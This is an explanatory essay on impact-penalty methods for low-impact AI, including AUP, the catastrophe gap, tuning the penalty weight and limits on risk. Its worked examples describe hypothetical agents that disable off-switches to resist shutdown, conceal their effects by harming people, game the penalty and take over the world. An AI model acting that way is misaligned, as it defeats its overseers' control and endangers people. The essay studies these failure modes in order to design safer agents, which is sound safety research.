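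If useful work disturbs the orbits and a catastrophe does not, the impact gap is far below 1. A catastrophe that also has a higher proxy utility then scores higher than the useful plan at every penalty weight. The AI could even have a reason to kill everyone if this helped it keep the planets on course.

Limiting the measure to predictable effects does not solve this, because the AI in the orbit problem can estimate what will happen to the planets. Armstrong and Levinstein use that limit to exclude chance effects. In their example, an AI makes breakfast for a capricious voter whose vote decides an election. He chooses Alice over Bob partly because he had apricots instead of biscuits. Nobody could have predicted this, so the breakfast should count as low impact.

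Naiff and Goel conclude that an impact measure needs some information about what people care about, which they argue is easier to learn than human values as a whole. Rough proxies may be enough, since even someone who cares only about the consequences of the moon disappearing would consider it a large impact. People also agree more about how much an event matters than about whether it is good. Gandhi and Hitler, for example, would have agreed that invading Poland had a large impact. Where people disagree about the size of an impact, a cautious designer could use the highest estimate.

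That rule is safe for catastrophes but can penalize useful work too heavily. Suppose everyone rates a catastrophe at 10 and nearly everyone rates the useful plan at 1, but one person rates the plan at 5 because it disturbs something important to her. Using the highest estimates reduces the gap from a factor of 10 to a factor of 2, which is too small for the guarantee in TurnTrout's example. Naiff and Goel accept that overestimating impact makes the agent somewhat less useful. A designer who relies on the catastrophe gap argument has to limit both overestimates and underestimates of impact.

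In *World State is the Wrong Abstraction for Impact*, TurnTrout (2019) argues that impact happens to agents, through changes in what they can achieve, so we should stop measuring it by the state of the world. He observes that jumbling stars that nobody can ever reach would be an enormous physical change but wouldn't matter to us.

AUP also discounts future rewards, multiplying them by a factor, γ, for each step of delay. Turner and colleagues set γ to 0.996 by default. At that rate, a reward 10,000 steps away counts for about 4 × 10^−18 of an immediate one, so a change in the planets' orbits a billion years from now hardly affects the penalty. A real catastrophe that took long enough to develop would also barely affect it.

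A further difficulty is that AUP measures the agent's own abilities rather than people's. Human extinction gets a high penalty only if it makes the agent much better or worse at pursuing its auxiliary goals. The conjecture gives a reason to expect such a change when the agent kills people to take their resources or to stop them from switching it off. AUP therefore needs less information about human values than a measure of important features, but it relies more heavily on the conjecture.

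### Effects that arrive late

AUP's one-step comparison with doing nothing can miss most of an action's effect. Turner and colleagues describe an agent that will shut down unless it disables its off-switch at one of the first two steps. The only auxiliary goal gives it one point for every step that it stays on. Staying on forever is worth

1 + γ + γ² + … = 1/(1 − γ)

which is 250 when γ is 0.996. A shutdown agent earns nothing, so the penalty for disabling the switch should be about 250.

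The one-step comparison gives a much smaller penalty. The value of doing nothing now assumes that the agent will pursue the auxiliary goal as well as possible from the next step, which means disabling the switch then. Turner and colleagues calculate the value of waiting as γ/(1 − γ), or 249, so the penalty for disabling the switch immediately is 1. Their description of the example seems to imply a penalty of 0, because an agent that waits one step and then disables the switch is never off. With a penalty of 1 for disabling the switch and an unscaled penalty of 0.5 for a useful plan, the gap falls from 500 to 2.

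Rollouts, which project events further forward, fix this problem. The agent uses a model of its environment to predict what will happen if it disables the switch and then does nothing for several steps, and what will happen if it does nothing from the start. It then compares how well it could pursue the auxiliary goals at the end of each prediction. The agent is still on in the first and off in the second, so the penalty is again large. The fix works because, when the agent calculates the value of doing nothing, it can no longer assume that it will disable the switch a moment later.

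In the simulations that used this repair, the projections ran until the ninth step. Real harms may take much longer, and Naiff and Goel note that the designer must make the projections long enough to include them. They also point out that doing nothing is sometimes dangerous. A self-driving car that stops steering as it enters a bend will crash. A longer projection includes the crash in the baseline, so ordinary steering can appear to have a huge impact. This can narrow the gap by raising the measured impact of useful work.

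The agent could instead choose a whole policy for the window and compare it with doing nothing for the same period. Naiff and Goel warn that this again gives the agent an incentive to undo its own effects within the window, and still misses effects that arrive afterwards. They consider some undoing desirable, since a robot that opens a door to fetch groceries should also close it.

### Small changes that add up

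An agent can also cause a large change through many small steps. This lowers the penalty in one version of AUP, which divides each change by the agent's current total ability. Suppose an agent becomes ten times as able to pursue its auxiliary goals. If this happens in one step, the change is nine times its original ability and the scaled penalty is 9. If its ability grows by 1% per step, the tenfold increase takes about 231 steps, each with a penalty of 0.01, for a total of about 2.3. The total would be even lower with discounting, or if the measure missed part of each gain. With a useful plan of impact 1, slow growth lowers the gap from 9 to 2.3, which is too small for the simple guarantee. Dividing every change by the agent's starting ability would restore the total to 9.

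Changing the units does not solve the same problem for separate systems. Armstrong and Levinstein warn that a series of low-impact AIs could together have a large impact even if none does individually. If a thousand AIs each have an impact of 0.01 and their effects add up, the total is 10, as much as the catastrophe in the three-plan example, but each AI is penalized only for its own 0.01. TurnTrout excludes such cases from the conjecture, which concerns the effects of a single AI.

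Armstrong and Levinstein's remedy is to make each AI indifferent to the existence and outputs of the others. This could stop the AIs from relying on one another to complete a harmful plan, but their independent effects could still add up, for example if a thousand AIs each took a little water from the same river. Armstrong and Levinstein call the remedy a patch for one particular problem, and caution that people stop patching an idea when they can no longer think of reasons it is unsafe, which may be before it is safe.

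An agent may also use others to make changes that its own penalty would discourage. A measure of the world's features is less vulnerable to this than AUP because it counts a change no matter who makes it.

### Measured impact and real harm

AUP's scaling can also turn an enormous difference in harm into a small difference in impact. If an agent loses every ability that the auxiliary goals measure, PENALTY equals SCALE and the scaled penalty is 1, the highest score any loss can get in a single step. In Turner and colleagues' simulations, an episode ends when the agent reaches its goal, so it can't pursue anything else afterward. Finishing the task therefore gets the same scaled penalty of 1.

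Gains in ability can score higher, but only if the agent has room to improve. Suppose the auxiliary rewards cannot exceed 1 per step. An agent that could already obtain a tenth of the maximum total can gain at most nine times its present ability, so its largest one-step penalty is 9. For an agent that could already obtain half, the largest penalty is 1. The more capable agent can probably do more harm, but there is a smaller range of penalties to separate its worst actions from its useful ones.

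Turner and colleagues also suggest a different normaliser, the penalty of some mild action, which can remove this ceiling. If that action changes the agent's total ability by 1%, losing all ability scores 100 instead of 1. But a useful plan that changes ability by 5% now scores 5 instead of 0.05, so the total loss still scores 20 times as high as the plan. Only the units have changed. A higher ceiling therefore helps only if the normaliser treats the two plans differently, or if the catastrophe already changes the agent's abilities by much more than the useful plan does.

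The catastrophe gap argument requires the impact measure to score catastrophes sufficiently higher than useful plans. It is not enough for catastrophes to be far more harmful. In TurnTrout's example, a measure that scored human extinction at 10 and a useful plan at 1 would still provide a safe band, though it would enormously understate the difference in harm. If it scored them at 1.5 and 1, the guarantee would fail, even though extinction would be just as bad.

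## When useful work itself has high impact

The impact gap can shrink because a catastrophe scores too low or because useful work scores too high. Armstrong and Levinstein regard the second as the main problem with tuning the penalty weight. They suspect that an AI often cannot achieve anything visible without having a large impact. People may report, share and comment on what it did, which could affect economic policy, philosophy and the whole future development of AI. If the AI can predict such effects, they count towards its penalty. There is then "no safe range for μ" (the penalty weight), because the AI must either do nothing or have a large impact.

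Suppose that the useful plan directly causes an impact of d, that the catastrophe directly causes an impact of D, and that news of the AI's activity adds the same amount, v, to each. Then

impact gap = (D + v) / (d + v)

As v grows, the gap approaches 1. The table applies this to the three-plan agent, where d is 1, D is 10, and the two plans have proxy utilities of 0.7 and 1.

| Impact of the news (v) | Useful plan's impact | Catastrophe's impact | Impact gap | Safe band |
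|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 10 | 10 | 0.033 to 0.7 |
| 5 | 6 | 15 | 2.5 | 0.033 to 0.117 |
| 15 | 16 | 25 | 1.56 | 0.033 to 0.044 |
| 20 | 21 | 30 | 1.43 | None |
| 100 | 101 | 110 | 1.09 | None |

The bottom of the band stays at 0.033 because the news adds the same impact to both plans, so it cancels out when the agent compares them. The top falls because the useful plan must also beat doing nothing, and doing nothing makes no news.

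If the measure has a maximum, the news alone could bring both plans to it, and the gap would be exactly 1. *low impact*, an article from the explanatory site Arbital, makes the general point that when every action already has the maximum impact, the penalty no longer affects the agent's choice. Any weight low enough to let the agent act would then let it choose the catastrophe, which has the higher proxy utility.

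The objection therefore depends on the size of v. Armstrong and Levinstein count only predictable changes, which should keep v down, since an AI could predict that people will discuss its success without predicting which policies they will adopt as a result. The size of v also depends on the baseline. If people already expect software to filter their email, another program that does it well will attract little attention. The objection is strongest for the first AI to do something remarkable. Armstrong and Levinstein would also seal the AI in a box so that nobody outside could see whether it was on, and any visible impact would have to come from its decisions.

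An agent might also reduce v by hiding its success. In *low impact*, an AI that has painted every car pink might obscure people's vision so that they don't notice, and an AI that has cured cancer might kill enough people to keep the death rate level. If the honest plan has an impact of 21 and a concealed version has the same proxy utility but an impact of 5, the agent prefers the concealed version at every positive weight.

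*Towards a New Impact Measure* (TurnTrout, 2018), the post that introduced AUP, lists concealment among the ways to game the penalty. Its proposed remedy, intent verification, further penalizes any step that does not make the task easier than doing nothing would. Obscuring people's vision doesn't help to paint a car, so the agent would receive the extra penalty for it. TurnTrout acknowledges that the test is less reliable when a single "action" is as broad as going to the store and buying food, because the agent can hide an unnecessary step inside it. Even if the test works perfectly, it only removes the concealed plan, and the honest plan still has an impact of 21.

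### Modest tasks and ambitious ones

For a modest task such as painting one car, the news is a by-product, and the designer can try to keep it small. Other tasks are harder because their purpose is to make a large change. A cure for cancer would reduce hospitals' incomes and raise the world's population, and an accurate impact measure should give it a high score.

In Armstrong and Levinstein's example, an AI could deflect an asteroid heading for Earth by aiming a laser. A low-impact AI would refuse, because saving the Earth changes the future enormously compared with letting the asteroid hit. Suppose that deflecting the asteroid has an impact of 100, and that deflecting it and then taking over the world has an impact of 110 and a proxy utility of 1. The gap is only 110/100, or 1.1. By the condition for three plans, a safe band exists only if the deflection alone has a proxy utility above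 100/110, or about 0.91. If the designer gives it 0.95, the band runs from 0.005 to 0.0095. High impact alone therefore doesn't rule out a safe band, but the designer has to give the deflection alone almost as much proxy utility as the deflection followed by a takeover.

This calculation assumes that the takeover adds to the impact of the deflection, which may not be true. The baseline is a world in which the asteroid kills everyone. An AI that deflects the asteroid and then kills everyone itself leaves a world closer to that baseline than an AI that deflects it and lets people live. If the plan that kills everyone has an impact of 60 and at least as high a proxy utility as the rescue, the agent prefers it at every positive weight. Inaction is also no longer a safe fallback, because everyone dies even though its impact is zero by definition.

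AUP would discourage the rescue for a different reason. In *Towards a New Impact Measure*, TurnTrout proves that a sufficiently strict penalty stops an agent from resisting shutdown, and notes that the theorem covers anything in the environment that might disable the agent. That includes an asteroid that would destroy the agent, so AUP gives deflecting it a high penalty, as it does disabling an off-switch.

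Some researchers think an AI has to do something on this scale to be worth building. In *AGI Ruin* (2022), Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute asks for a powerful general AI that carries out "some pivotal superhuman engineering task". He would accept one with a less than 50% chance of killing more than a billion people, but the task still has to be pivotal, meaning it decisively improves humanity's prospects. He requires this because he worries that one developer's harmless AI would not stop another developer from building a lethal one.

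A pivotal act has a vast impact by design. *low impact* gives the example of preventing an AI from turning many galaxies into paperclips. An agent penalized for that result might choose the version of the act least likely to work, or take further steps to restore the original risk.

*Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes* offers an alternative in which many institutions bring about the outcome together and none performs a pivotal act alone. The essay presents this as safer for relations between AI laboratories and militaries, but notes that it requires solving many difficult coordination problems. This approach would suit low-impact AIs better because many small contributions could add up to a large change, although harmful effects could add up in the same way.

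### Value independence, safety and usefulness

A more general objection is that impact and value differ, so no measure of impact can reliably separate good changes from bad ones. On the AXRP podcast, Victoria Krakovna, the first author of the relative reachability paper, said that an impact measure probably cannot be both value-agnostic and useful. She credited the point to Rohin Shah, another AI safety researcher. Shah said he believed, but had not proved, that a measure cannot simultaneously be independent of human values, prevent every catastrophe and leave the AI able to do useful work.

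It is easy for an impact measure to have any two of three properties: independence from human values, safety and usefulness. A measure that gives every plan an impact of zero is independent of human values and permits useful work, but it also permits catastrophes. A measure that gives every plan except inaction an impact of 2 is also independent of human values. If λ is 1 and proxy utility is at most 1, the agent never acts, so it causes no catastrophes but does no useful work. A measure built on a detailed and accurate model of what people care about could be both safe and useful, but it would depend on human values.

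Getting all three is difficult because a welcome change and a terrible one can be equally large. Daniel Filan, the host of AXRP, gave the example of someone deliberately steering a hurricane into an important city. He asked how this differs from an effect that shouldn't count, except that people care more about one than the other. If a measure ignores what people care about, it may give both the same score, and then no penalty weight can separate them. The orbit imbalance problem is an extreme case in which the harmless change gets the higher score.

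However, the catastrophe gap argument needs only a gap between catastrophes and the useful plans the designer wants, so all three properties could hold together for modest tasks and fail for ambitious ones. Shah expected the failures to begin at a fairly low level of ambition. His test case was designing a robot to care for elderly people, partly because the design might help someone build a dangerous AI.

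TurnTrout replied that people often mistake "I don't see how to do this" for "it can't be done", and that earlier pessimism about impact measures had proved too strong. Shah accepted the caution but still wanted anyone proposing a measure to explain why his argument did not apply to it.

*Towards a New Impact Measure* contains part of such an explanation. It calls an action objectively impactful if people can recognise its impact without appealing to complicated human values. TurnTrout infers that the reason for the impact must then be fairly simple and shared by many other goals, so AUP will penalize the action. This is a plausible reason to expect high scores for catastrophes such as the destruction of a planet, but it doesn't show that a disaster that is terrible only by human standards would score highly. It also applies equally to good actions, so a welcome change on the scale of the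 asteroid rescue gets a high score too.

TurnTrout adds that AUP can pick up some information about values from how people react. Suppose people would shut the agent down if they saw it do something they disliked, and a certain action would raise the chance of shutdown from 1% to 51%. A shut-down agent can't pursue any auxiliary goal, so the action roughly halves the agent's expected ability to pursue them all. It therefore gets a large penalty, even though the designer never specified why people would object.

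This helps only with harm that people would notice in time to respond. TurnTrout accepts that the agent might still do small bad things if it were practically certain that nobody would find out. Approval also cannot make the penalty for an ambitious task small. If everyone wants the asteroid deflected, the agent has no reason to fear shutdown for deflecting it, but it is still penalized for surviving. Setting the penalty's weight may also require a value judgement, since TurnTrout knows of no robust, automatic way to find the lowest workable and safe level of impact without one.

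### Exempting the intended result

Designers cannot list every harm they want to avoid, but they often know exactly what good they want, as Armstrong and Levinstein point out. Designers could therefore exclude that good from the penalty.

*low impact* explains why the most obvious exemption, for everything that follows from completing the task, allows too much. If the AI paints cars with self-replicating pink nanomachines, their later spread would be exempt because it also follows from painting the cars. The designer could instead exempt only the consequences that most ways of completing the task would have. Most ways of painting a car pink lead people to notice, and very few destroy the world, so only the noticing would be exempt. This can still allow too much, because an AI told to shut down a nuclear power plant should try to prevent any release of radioactivity, even if a typical shutdown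 would release some.

Armstrong and Levinstein propose narrower exemptions. The simplest applies to an AI whose only intended output is a message. If the AI is off, another system produces a random message, so that any given message has some chance of appearing without the AI. Let X mean that the AI is on, ¬X that it is off, O that a particular message appears, and V a full set of answers to the list of questions about the world. The impact is then

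R = max |P(V | X, O) − P(V | ¬X, O)|

where the maximum is over all possible sets of answers. This compares a world in which the AI wrote the message with a world in which the same message appeared by chance. The chance can be minute. If the other system picks 20 characters at random from 27 symbols, it produces a given message about once in 4 × 10^28 attempts. The size of this chance doesn't matter, because both probabilities already assume that the message appeared. Whatever people do after reading the message, they do in both worlds, so these effects cancel out.

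The penalty still covers breaking into other computers or escaping from the box, but it gives no protection against the message itself. If the message contains instructions that lead its readers to disaster, the disaster's impact also cancels out. The exemption thus reduces the measured impact of both useful and catastrophic advice, and one catastrophic message with a high enough proxy utility is enough to remove the safe range.

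Another version exempts an announced success instead of the message. Suppose the AI recommends one of a thousand stocks, or, if the AI is off, a stock is chosen at random. A year later, if the chosen stock has outperformed all the others, the owners announce that the advice was good. This announcement, A, replaces O in the formula. The AI's penalty now depends on how much a world where its advice won differs from one where a random choice won. The effects of becoming rich are in both worlds and cancel out. Without the AI, the chance of success is 1 in 1,000, and a good AI can raise it greatly. Armstrong and Levinstein call this a "probability pump".

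They warn against making the announcement the AI's goal, because the AI might produce the announcement without the success. Using the announcement as a condition is safer, since nobody in the world without the AI has a reason to fake it. A message that also manipulated its readers would make the two worlds differ, so the AI would be penalized for the manipulation.

This is safe only if the success has a reasonable chance of happening without the AI. Stock picking meets that condition much better than a feat only a superhuman AI could perform. A world in which such a feat happened by luck would be very strange, and the AI only has to make the actual world resemble that one. The formula also doesn't limit the AI's impact if nobody makes the announcement, so a designer would need a second penalty for failures.

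### Two agents that each assume the other is off

The asteroid case needs a different arrangement, for which Armstrong and Levinstein imagine two AIs, Alice and Bob. Alice's task is to output the correct x-coordinate for the laser, and Bob's is to output the y-coordinate. Alice has a low-impact objective only for the case where Bob is off, and is indifferent to what happens if he is on. If he is off, the laser has no correct y-coordinate and misses, so her answer changes very little. She therefore gives the correct x-coordinate, even if she is almost certain that Bob is on. Bob reasons the same way about Alice. Both are on, so the laser hits the asteroid.

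If the rescue has an impact of 100 but an unused coordinate has an impact of 0.1, each AI is penalized only for the 0.1. A weight of 1 leaves each with a strong reason to answer correctly and would still deter an escape with an impact of 10. Armstrong and Levinstein argue that this also stops Alice from hiding something dangerous in her answer, because doing so would increase her penalty in the world where Bob is off.

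The penalty doesn't cover harm that occurs only when both AIs' answers are used. If a direct hit broke the asteroid into pieces that fell on a city, neither AI would be penalised, because each considers only a world in which the laser misses. The designer therefore has to be right that hitting the asteroid is a good idea. The task must also divide into parts that have almost no effect alone, and the AIs must not discover that they are both on. Two robots that could see each other would each have to act as if the other were inactive while watching it move, and Armstrong and Levinstein expect their behaviour to become undefined.

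Armstrong and Levinstein suggest that each AI might instead learn general concepts of low impact, such as not taking over the world, from the case where the other AI is off. It would then build a subagent that follows these concepts in every case. But the concept "nothing happens if the other AI is off, and a nuclear war starts if it is on" also fits the case where the other AI is off. People can see that this concept is artificial, but Armstrong and Levinstein know of no easy way to exclude all such concepts.

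The penalty can also miss a large impact by accident. *Low impact* describes two AIs with the same task, each of which takes over if the other fails. Each calculates that the work would get done without it, so its own impact is close to zero, however large the impact of the work. An agent might even build such a backup itself, and a catastrophe could then incur as small a penalty as giving the laser a single coordinate.

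### The narrower defence

TurnTrout doubts that anyone can or should build a low-impact agent that is also an ambitious "singleton", an agent with control over the whole world. At the end of *Reframing Impact*, he gave a 65% chance that some version of AUP solves the problem of side effects for subhuman agents across an extremely wide class of real-world tasks. That estimate does not cover superhuman agents, so it also excludes Yudkowsky's pivotal engineering task.

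Within these limits, the "no safe range" objection is much weaker. An agent that makes a few paperclips or sorts a warehouse can succeed without making much news, and a catastrophe could still have many times the impact of that success. For a cure for cancer or the asteroid rescue, the original claim fails without an exemption from the penalty. With an exemption, the designer can still hope for a gap between the intended result and catastrophes that arise by other routes, but needs another way to ensure that the exempted message, announcement or pair of coordinates is safe.

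*Low impact* suggests that people could provide some of that assurance. The designer would approve a short list of expected effects, such as cancer patients noticing that they feel better, and the AI would minimise the rest. Alternatively, the AI would list the large effects of its plan in order of size and ask its operators about them before acting. The impact measure would then only need to find the large effects, and the operators would judge whether they were good. Relying on their approval makes the method depend on human values, and it may give the AI a reason to influence what they approve.

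## Jumps from inaction to catastrophe, and small risks of catastrophe

A designer who doesn't know the right penalty weight might start with a very high one and lower it until the agent does something useful. Armstrong and Levinstein compare this to turning a dial. The safe zone between inaction and danger could be tiny or missing, though people may imagine it as wide. The designer might reduce the weight a million times while the agent does nothing, and the next reduction might skip any useful settings and land on a dangerous one.

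With a finite list of plans, the agent's behaviour changes only when the penalty strength crosses a switching point. Reductions that don't cross one have no visible effect, so the agent's inaction gives no warning that a slightly lower penalty would make it act.

An agent can jump from inaction to catastrophe even when the safe band is wide. In the original three-plan example, the band runs from about 0.033 to 0.7. Suppose the designer starts at a weight of 1,000,000 and subtracts 1 each time. After 999,999 reductions the weight is 1, and the agent still does nothing. The next reduction removes the penalty, and the agent chooses the catastrophe. *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* (Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans, 2021) makes the same point about fixed steps and extends it to other common ways of tuning a weight. Smaller steps would solve the problem in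 this example, but they can't help when no safe band exists.

### Useful plans that no weight selects

If the useful plan has a utility of 0.05 instead of 0.7, there is no band despite the tenfold gap in impact, because the plan lies below the straight line from inaction to the catastrophe on a graph of utility against impact. Points on that line correspond to gambles between the two. If the agent caused the catastrophe with a probability of 10% and otherwise did nothing, its expected impact would be 1 and its expected utility 0.1. The useful plan has the same impact but half the utility, so an agent that maximises the expected value of u − λI prefers the gamble at every weight λ.

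*Traversing Pareto Optimal Policies* (2024) shows that a weighted sum can miss nondominated policies if the agent has to act deterministically, but can find all of them if it may choose at random. Random choice doesn't help select the useful plan here, because once the agent can gamble, the gamble dominates that plan.

Learning agents also miss such options in practice. *Limitations of Scalarisation in MORL* (2025) tests several methods on a version of Deep Sea Treasure, a benchmark in which a submarine trades treasure value against travel time. Linear weighting did poorly at finding solutions where the curve of best trade-offs bows inward, and it lost some solutions it had found earlier in training. Chebyshev scalarisation, a nonlinear alternative, found several more but still missed part of the curve. Pareto Q-learning found most of the solutions, but it keeps a set of nondominated options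 instead of reducing each to a single score, so someone would still have to choose among them.

How the designer writes the proxy utility largely determines whether useful work scores as low as 0.05. Armstrong and Levinstein advise making a nearly perfect score easy to reach, which prevents this kind of jump if the designer knows how much output is enough.

Chaotic surroundings can also cause a jump. Lindner and colleagues point out that there, even an ordinary action such as moving about can eventually change the weather. Like the news of an AI's success, these changes can add to the impact of both harmless and harmful plans, which shrinks the gap. The agent then acts only at the lowest penalty weights, where the penalty may be too weak to prevent harm. The problem is worse for an agent that predicts its effects in detail, but Lindner and colleagues don't want to limit its predictions, because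 it needs them to avoid side effects.

They suggest comparing the probabilities of outcomes, as Armstrong and Levinstein do, so that unpredictable changes in the weather add little to the impact of moving. They knew of no working version of this idea at the time.

### A hard limit on impact

A hard limit of 5 on impact would select the useful plan even if that plan's utility were only 0.05, because the limit excludes the catastrophe and the useful plan is still better than doing nothing. Any nondominated plan is the best one under a limit equal to its own impact, so some limit selects it even if it lies below a line between two others.

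Lindner and colleagues note that λ can represent the Lagrange multiplier of an implied constraint, which is the weight at which the penalty and the constraint lead to the same choice. With a finite list of plans, every plan the penalty selects is also best under some limit, but the reverse need not be true. In this example, no weight selects the plan that is best under a limit of 5.

TurnTrout still prefers the penalty to a hard limit. He proves that if raising a hard limit produces a useful plan before any catastrophe, then lowering the penalty weight does too, as long as it produces that plan at all. The penalty can omit both useful plans and catastrophes, but it never changes the order of the plans that remain, and it tends to delay the catastrophes it doesn't omit.

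His other reason is that a penalty takes account of diminishing returns. Under a limit, the agent has no reason to keep its impact below the maximum allowed if more impact would raise its utility even slightly. Suppose that, besides the original useful plan, with a utility of 0.7 and an impact of 1, there is another with a utility of 0.71 and an impact of 4.9. Under a limit of 5, the agent chooses the second plan, accepting almost five times the impact for 0.01 more utility. With a penalty, it does so only when λ is below about 0.0026.

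These are good reasons to prefer a penalty when useful work scores well, but with a penalty alone, the agent still wouldn't choose a useful plan that scores 0.05. A designer could combine the two methods by applying the penalty only to plans whose impact is below 5. The agent would then choose the useful plan at any positive weight below 0.05, and the penalty would still discourage waste. However, the designer would have to choose two numbers instead of one.

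A hard limit on impact also can't make an AI choose a useful plan over a harmful one if the useful plan has both a lower score and a larger measured impact. Lindner and colleagues imagine an AI that runs a chemical plant and is penalized for the mass of waste it releases. Suppose one reaction scores 0.8 for production and releases a tonne of toxic waste, while another scores 0.7 and releases three tonnes of harmless waste. At high penalty weights the AI keeps the plant shut, and at lower ones it runs the toxic reaction. Any limit that permits the harmless reaction also permits the toxic one, which the AI would choose because it scores higher. The problem is that the impact measure is based on mass and ignores toxicity.

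Hard limits can also fail under uncertainty if they apply to expected impact, because the agent can mix the original useful plan with the catastrophe. Suppose the limit is 5. A gamble with a 5/9 chance of the useful plan and a 4/9 (44%) chance of the catastrophe has an expected impact of exactly 5, so the limit permits it. Its expected utility is 0.83, which is more than the useful plan's 0.7. An agent with a penalty weight of 0.2 would reject this gamble because, after the penalty, it is worth about −0.17, compared with 0.5 for the useful plan. Excluding the gamble with a hard limit requires applying the limit to every possible outcome or capping the probability of exceeding it.

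*A Demonstration of Issues with Value-Based Multiobjective Reinforcement Learning* (2020) gives another example of a threshold failing when outcomes are random. The agent had to reach a minimum average value on one objective and then finish as quickly as possible. It settled on a policy that was dominated, on average, by the one the designer wanted. In *Potential-based multiobjective reinforcement learning approaches to low-impact agents for AI safety* (2021), Vamplew, Foale and colleagues tested low-impact agents that rank the task and the impact separately instead of adding them, and found that noisy estimates interfered with this kind of choice. A small error near a threshold can make a forbidden plan look acceptable.

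### Small chances of catastrophe

In most of the examples so far, a plan either causes a catastrophe or doesn't. A real plan may do its job almost every time but carry a small risk of disaster. Vamplew and colleagues, citing a survey of safe reinforcement learning, point out that the policy with the best expected return can still carry an unacceptable risk of rare, very bad outcomes.

An impact penalty can have the same weakness. The following calculation extends the three-plan example and is not a result from TurnTrout or from Armstrong and Levinstein. Suppose the agent can add a shortcut to the original useful plan. The shortcut raises utility by 0.05, from 0.7 to 0.75, but has a probability ε of causing a catastrophe that adds 10 to the impact. Its expected extra impact is 10ε, so the agent refuses the shortcut only if

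10ελ > 0.05, or λ > 0.005/ε

When ε is 1%, λ must exceed 0.5 to deter the agent from taking the shortcut. The agent still does useful work at weights up to 0.7, so the weights between 0.5 and 0.7 form a narrow safe band. When ε is 0.1%, λ must exceed 5, but doing nothing already scores higher than the useful plan without the shortcut at weights above 0.7. As the designer lowers the weight, the agent switches from doing nothing to the useful plan with the shortcut at about 0.74. It never chooses the useful plan without the shortcut, because at every weight one of the other two options scores higher.

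The weight determines how much utility the agent loses from a catastrophe. At 0.7, the catastrophe's 10 extra units of impact reduce the agent's utility by 7. That is more than enough to deter a guaranteed catastrophe, since proxy utility can't exceed 1. However, a 0.1% chance of catastrophe reduces expected utility by only 0.007, which is much less than the 0.05 that the shortcut offers. A designer who thinks a catastrophe is millions of times worse than a failed task needs a much larger penalty, but raising the weight that far would stop the agent from doing the useful work.

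The only other way to increase the penalty for the shortcut is to have a larger gap. If the catastrophe adds K units of impact, the agent refuses the shortcut at some workable weight only when K exceeds 0.05/(0.7ε), or about 0.071/ε.

| Probability of catastrophe | Weight needed when the catastrophe adds 10 | Added impact needed for any safe weight |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.5 | 7.1 |
| 0.1% | 5 | 71 |
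| 0.01% | 50 | 710 |
| One in a million | 5,000 | 71,000 |

For a fixed gain in utility, the required gap therefore grows as 1/ε. If smaller risks also bring smaller gains, the gap grows more slowly. A shortcut with a 0.1% risk and a gain of 0.005 needs no larger gap than one with a 1% risk and a gain of 0.05. The hardest case is a shortcut that saves a lot of work at a tiny risk, such as skipping a slow safety check that almost never finds a fault.

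Risks small enough for a designer to accept on one task can add up over many. If an agent takes a 0.1% risk on each of 1,000 tasks, the chance of at least one catastrophe is about 63%. To keep the total risk near 0.1%, the designer has to make the agent refuse risks of about one in a million per task, which in this example requires a gap of about 71,000.

The calculation also assumes that the measure multiplies a catastrophe's impact by its probability. The definition in *low impact* does this, because its penalty is proportional to the expected distance between the outcome of the agent's policy and the outcome of doing nothing. Other measures can give a risk even less weight. Naiff and Goel describe some that compare expected values, which lets gains and losses cancel. Suppose an ability is worth 10 if the agent does nothing. A gamble with a 1% chance of reducing it to 0 and a 99% chance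 of raising it to 10.1 has an expected value of 9.999. The difference in expected values is 0.001, while the expected distance is about 0.2.

Armstrong and Levinstein's main measure can add almost no penalty for a small risk of catastrophe, because it counts only the largest change in the probability of any one description of the world. Suppose the useful plan changes one of these probabilities by 1%, and the shortcut shifts 0.1% of the total probability to catastrophic worlds. The largest change is still about 1%, so the penalty barely increases, and no practical penalty weight would make the agent refuse the shortcut.

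### Larger gaps, steeper penalties and limits on probability

Real gaps may be much larger than ten. The takeover Hobson imagined had an impact of 10^50, which is enough to deter even extremely small risks. This reply works only if the measure can assign such high scores. If the measure's maximum is 1, the gap can reach 71,000 only if useful work scores below about 0.000014.

A designer could also make the penalty rise faster than impact, for example by squaring it. In the shortcut example, the useful plan's impact of 1 still gives a penalty of 1, while the catastrophe raises the impact to 11 and the penalty to 121. The shortcut now adds 120ε to the expected penalty instead of 10ε. With ε at 0.1%, the agent refuses it when λ exceeds about 0.42, which is low enough to permit the useful work. The designer has to square the impact of each outcome before averaging. Squaring the expected impact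 of 1.01 instead would add only about 0.02 to the penalty, and λ would then have to exceed 2.5.

Squaring extends the range of risks that the agent refuses, but doesn't remove the limit. At a probability of 0.01%, the required weight is about 4.2, which is again too high. A steeper penalty would cover that case too, but *low impact* warns against making the penalty grow faster than probabilities shrink, because the agent would then spend all its effort on reducing tiny chances of enormous penalties. The article describes Yudkowsky's alarm at a proposed penalty with a denominator that could come very close to zero.

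Suppose an agent can imagine a series of accidents, each ten times less likely than the last and four times as impactful. If the penalty is proportional to impact, each accident adds 0.4 times as much to the expected penalty as the one before, so the total stays finite. If the penalty is proportional to the square of impact, each adds 1.6 times as much, and the total grows without limit as the agent considers more of the series. A ceiling on the penalty would prevent this, but it would also limit the penalty for a catastrophe.

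A third option is to limit the probability of catastrophe directly. *Probabilistic Constraint for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning* (2023) studies agents that maximise reward while keeping the chance of an unsafe event below a chosen level. It proves that this limit gives a better trade-off between reward and safety than the more common limit on expected total cost. In the running example, a designer could forbid any plan with more than a 0.05% chance of an impact above 5. The agent would then refuse the shortcut, with its 0.1% risk, however much utility it offered. The gap between useful work and catastrophe would only have to be large enough to fit a threshold, and it wouldn't have to grow as the risks became smaller.

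A limit on expected cost can provide the same protection if the designer sets it strictly enough. *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) assigns a cost to each step that the agent spends in an unsafe state. If the expected number of unsafe steps is at most 0.01, the chance of any unsafe step is at most 1%. This guarantee is exact when later costs count as much as earlier ones. However, this limit on expected cost is stricter than a 1% limit on probability. A policy with a 0.5% chance of being unsafe for all 100 steps of a task satisfies the limit on probability, but its expected number of unsafe steps is 0.5, which is 50 times the limit on expected cost.

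*ROSARL* (2023) keeps the penalty but attaches it to unsafe states, and derives the smallest penalty at which the best policy minimises the probability of reaching them. Smaller penalties can produce unsafe behaviour, and much larger ones can slow learning. Minimising a risk is more demanding than limiting it, because if useful work is even 0.01% more likely than inaction to end in an accident, an agent that puts minimising the risk first will do nothing. A designer who wants useful work therefore has to decide how much risk to accept.

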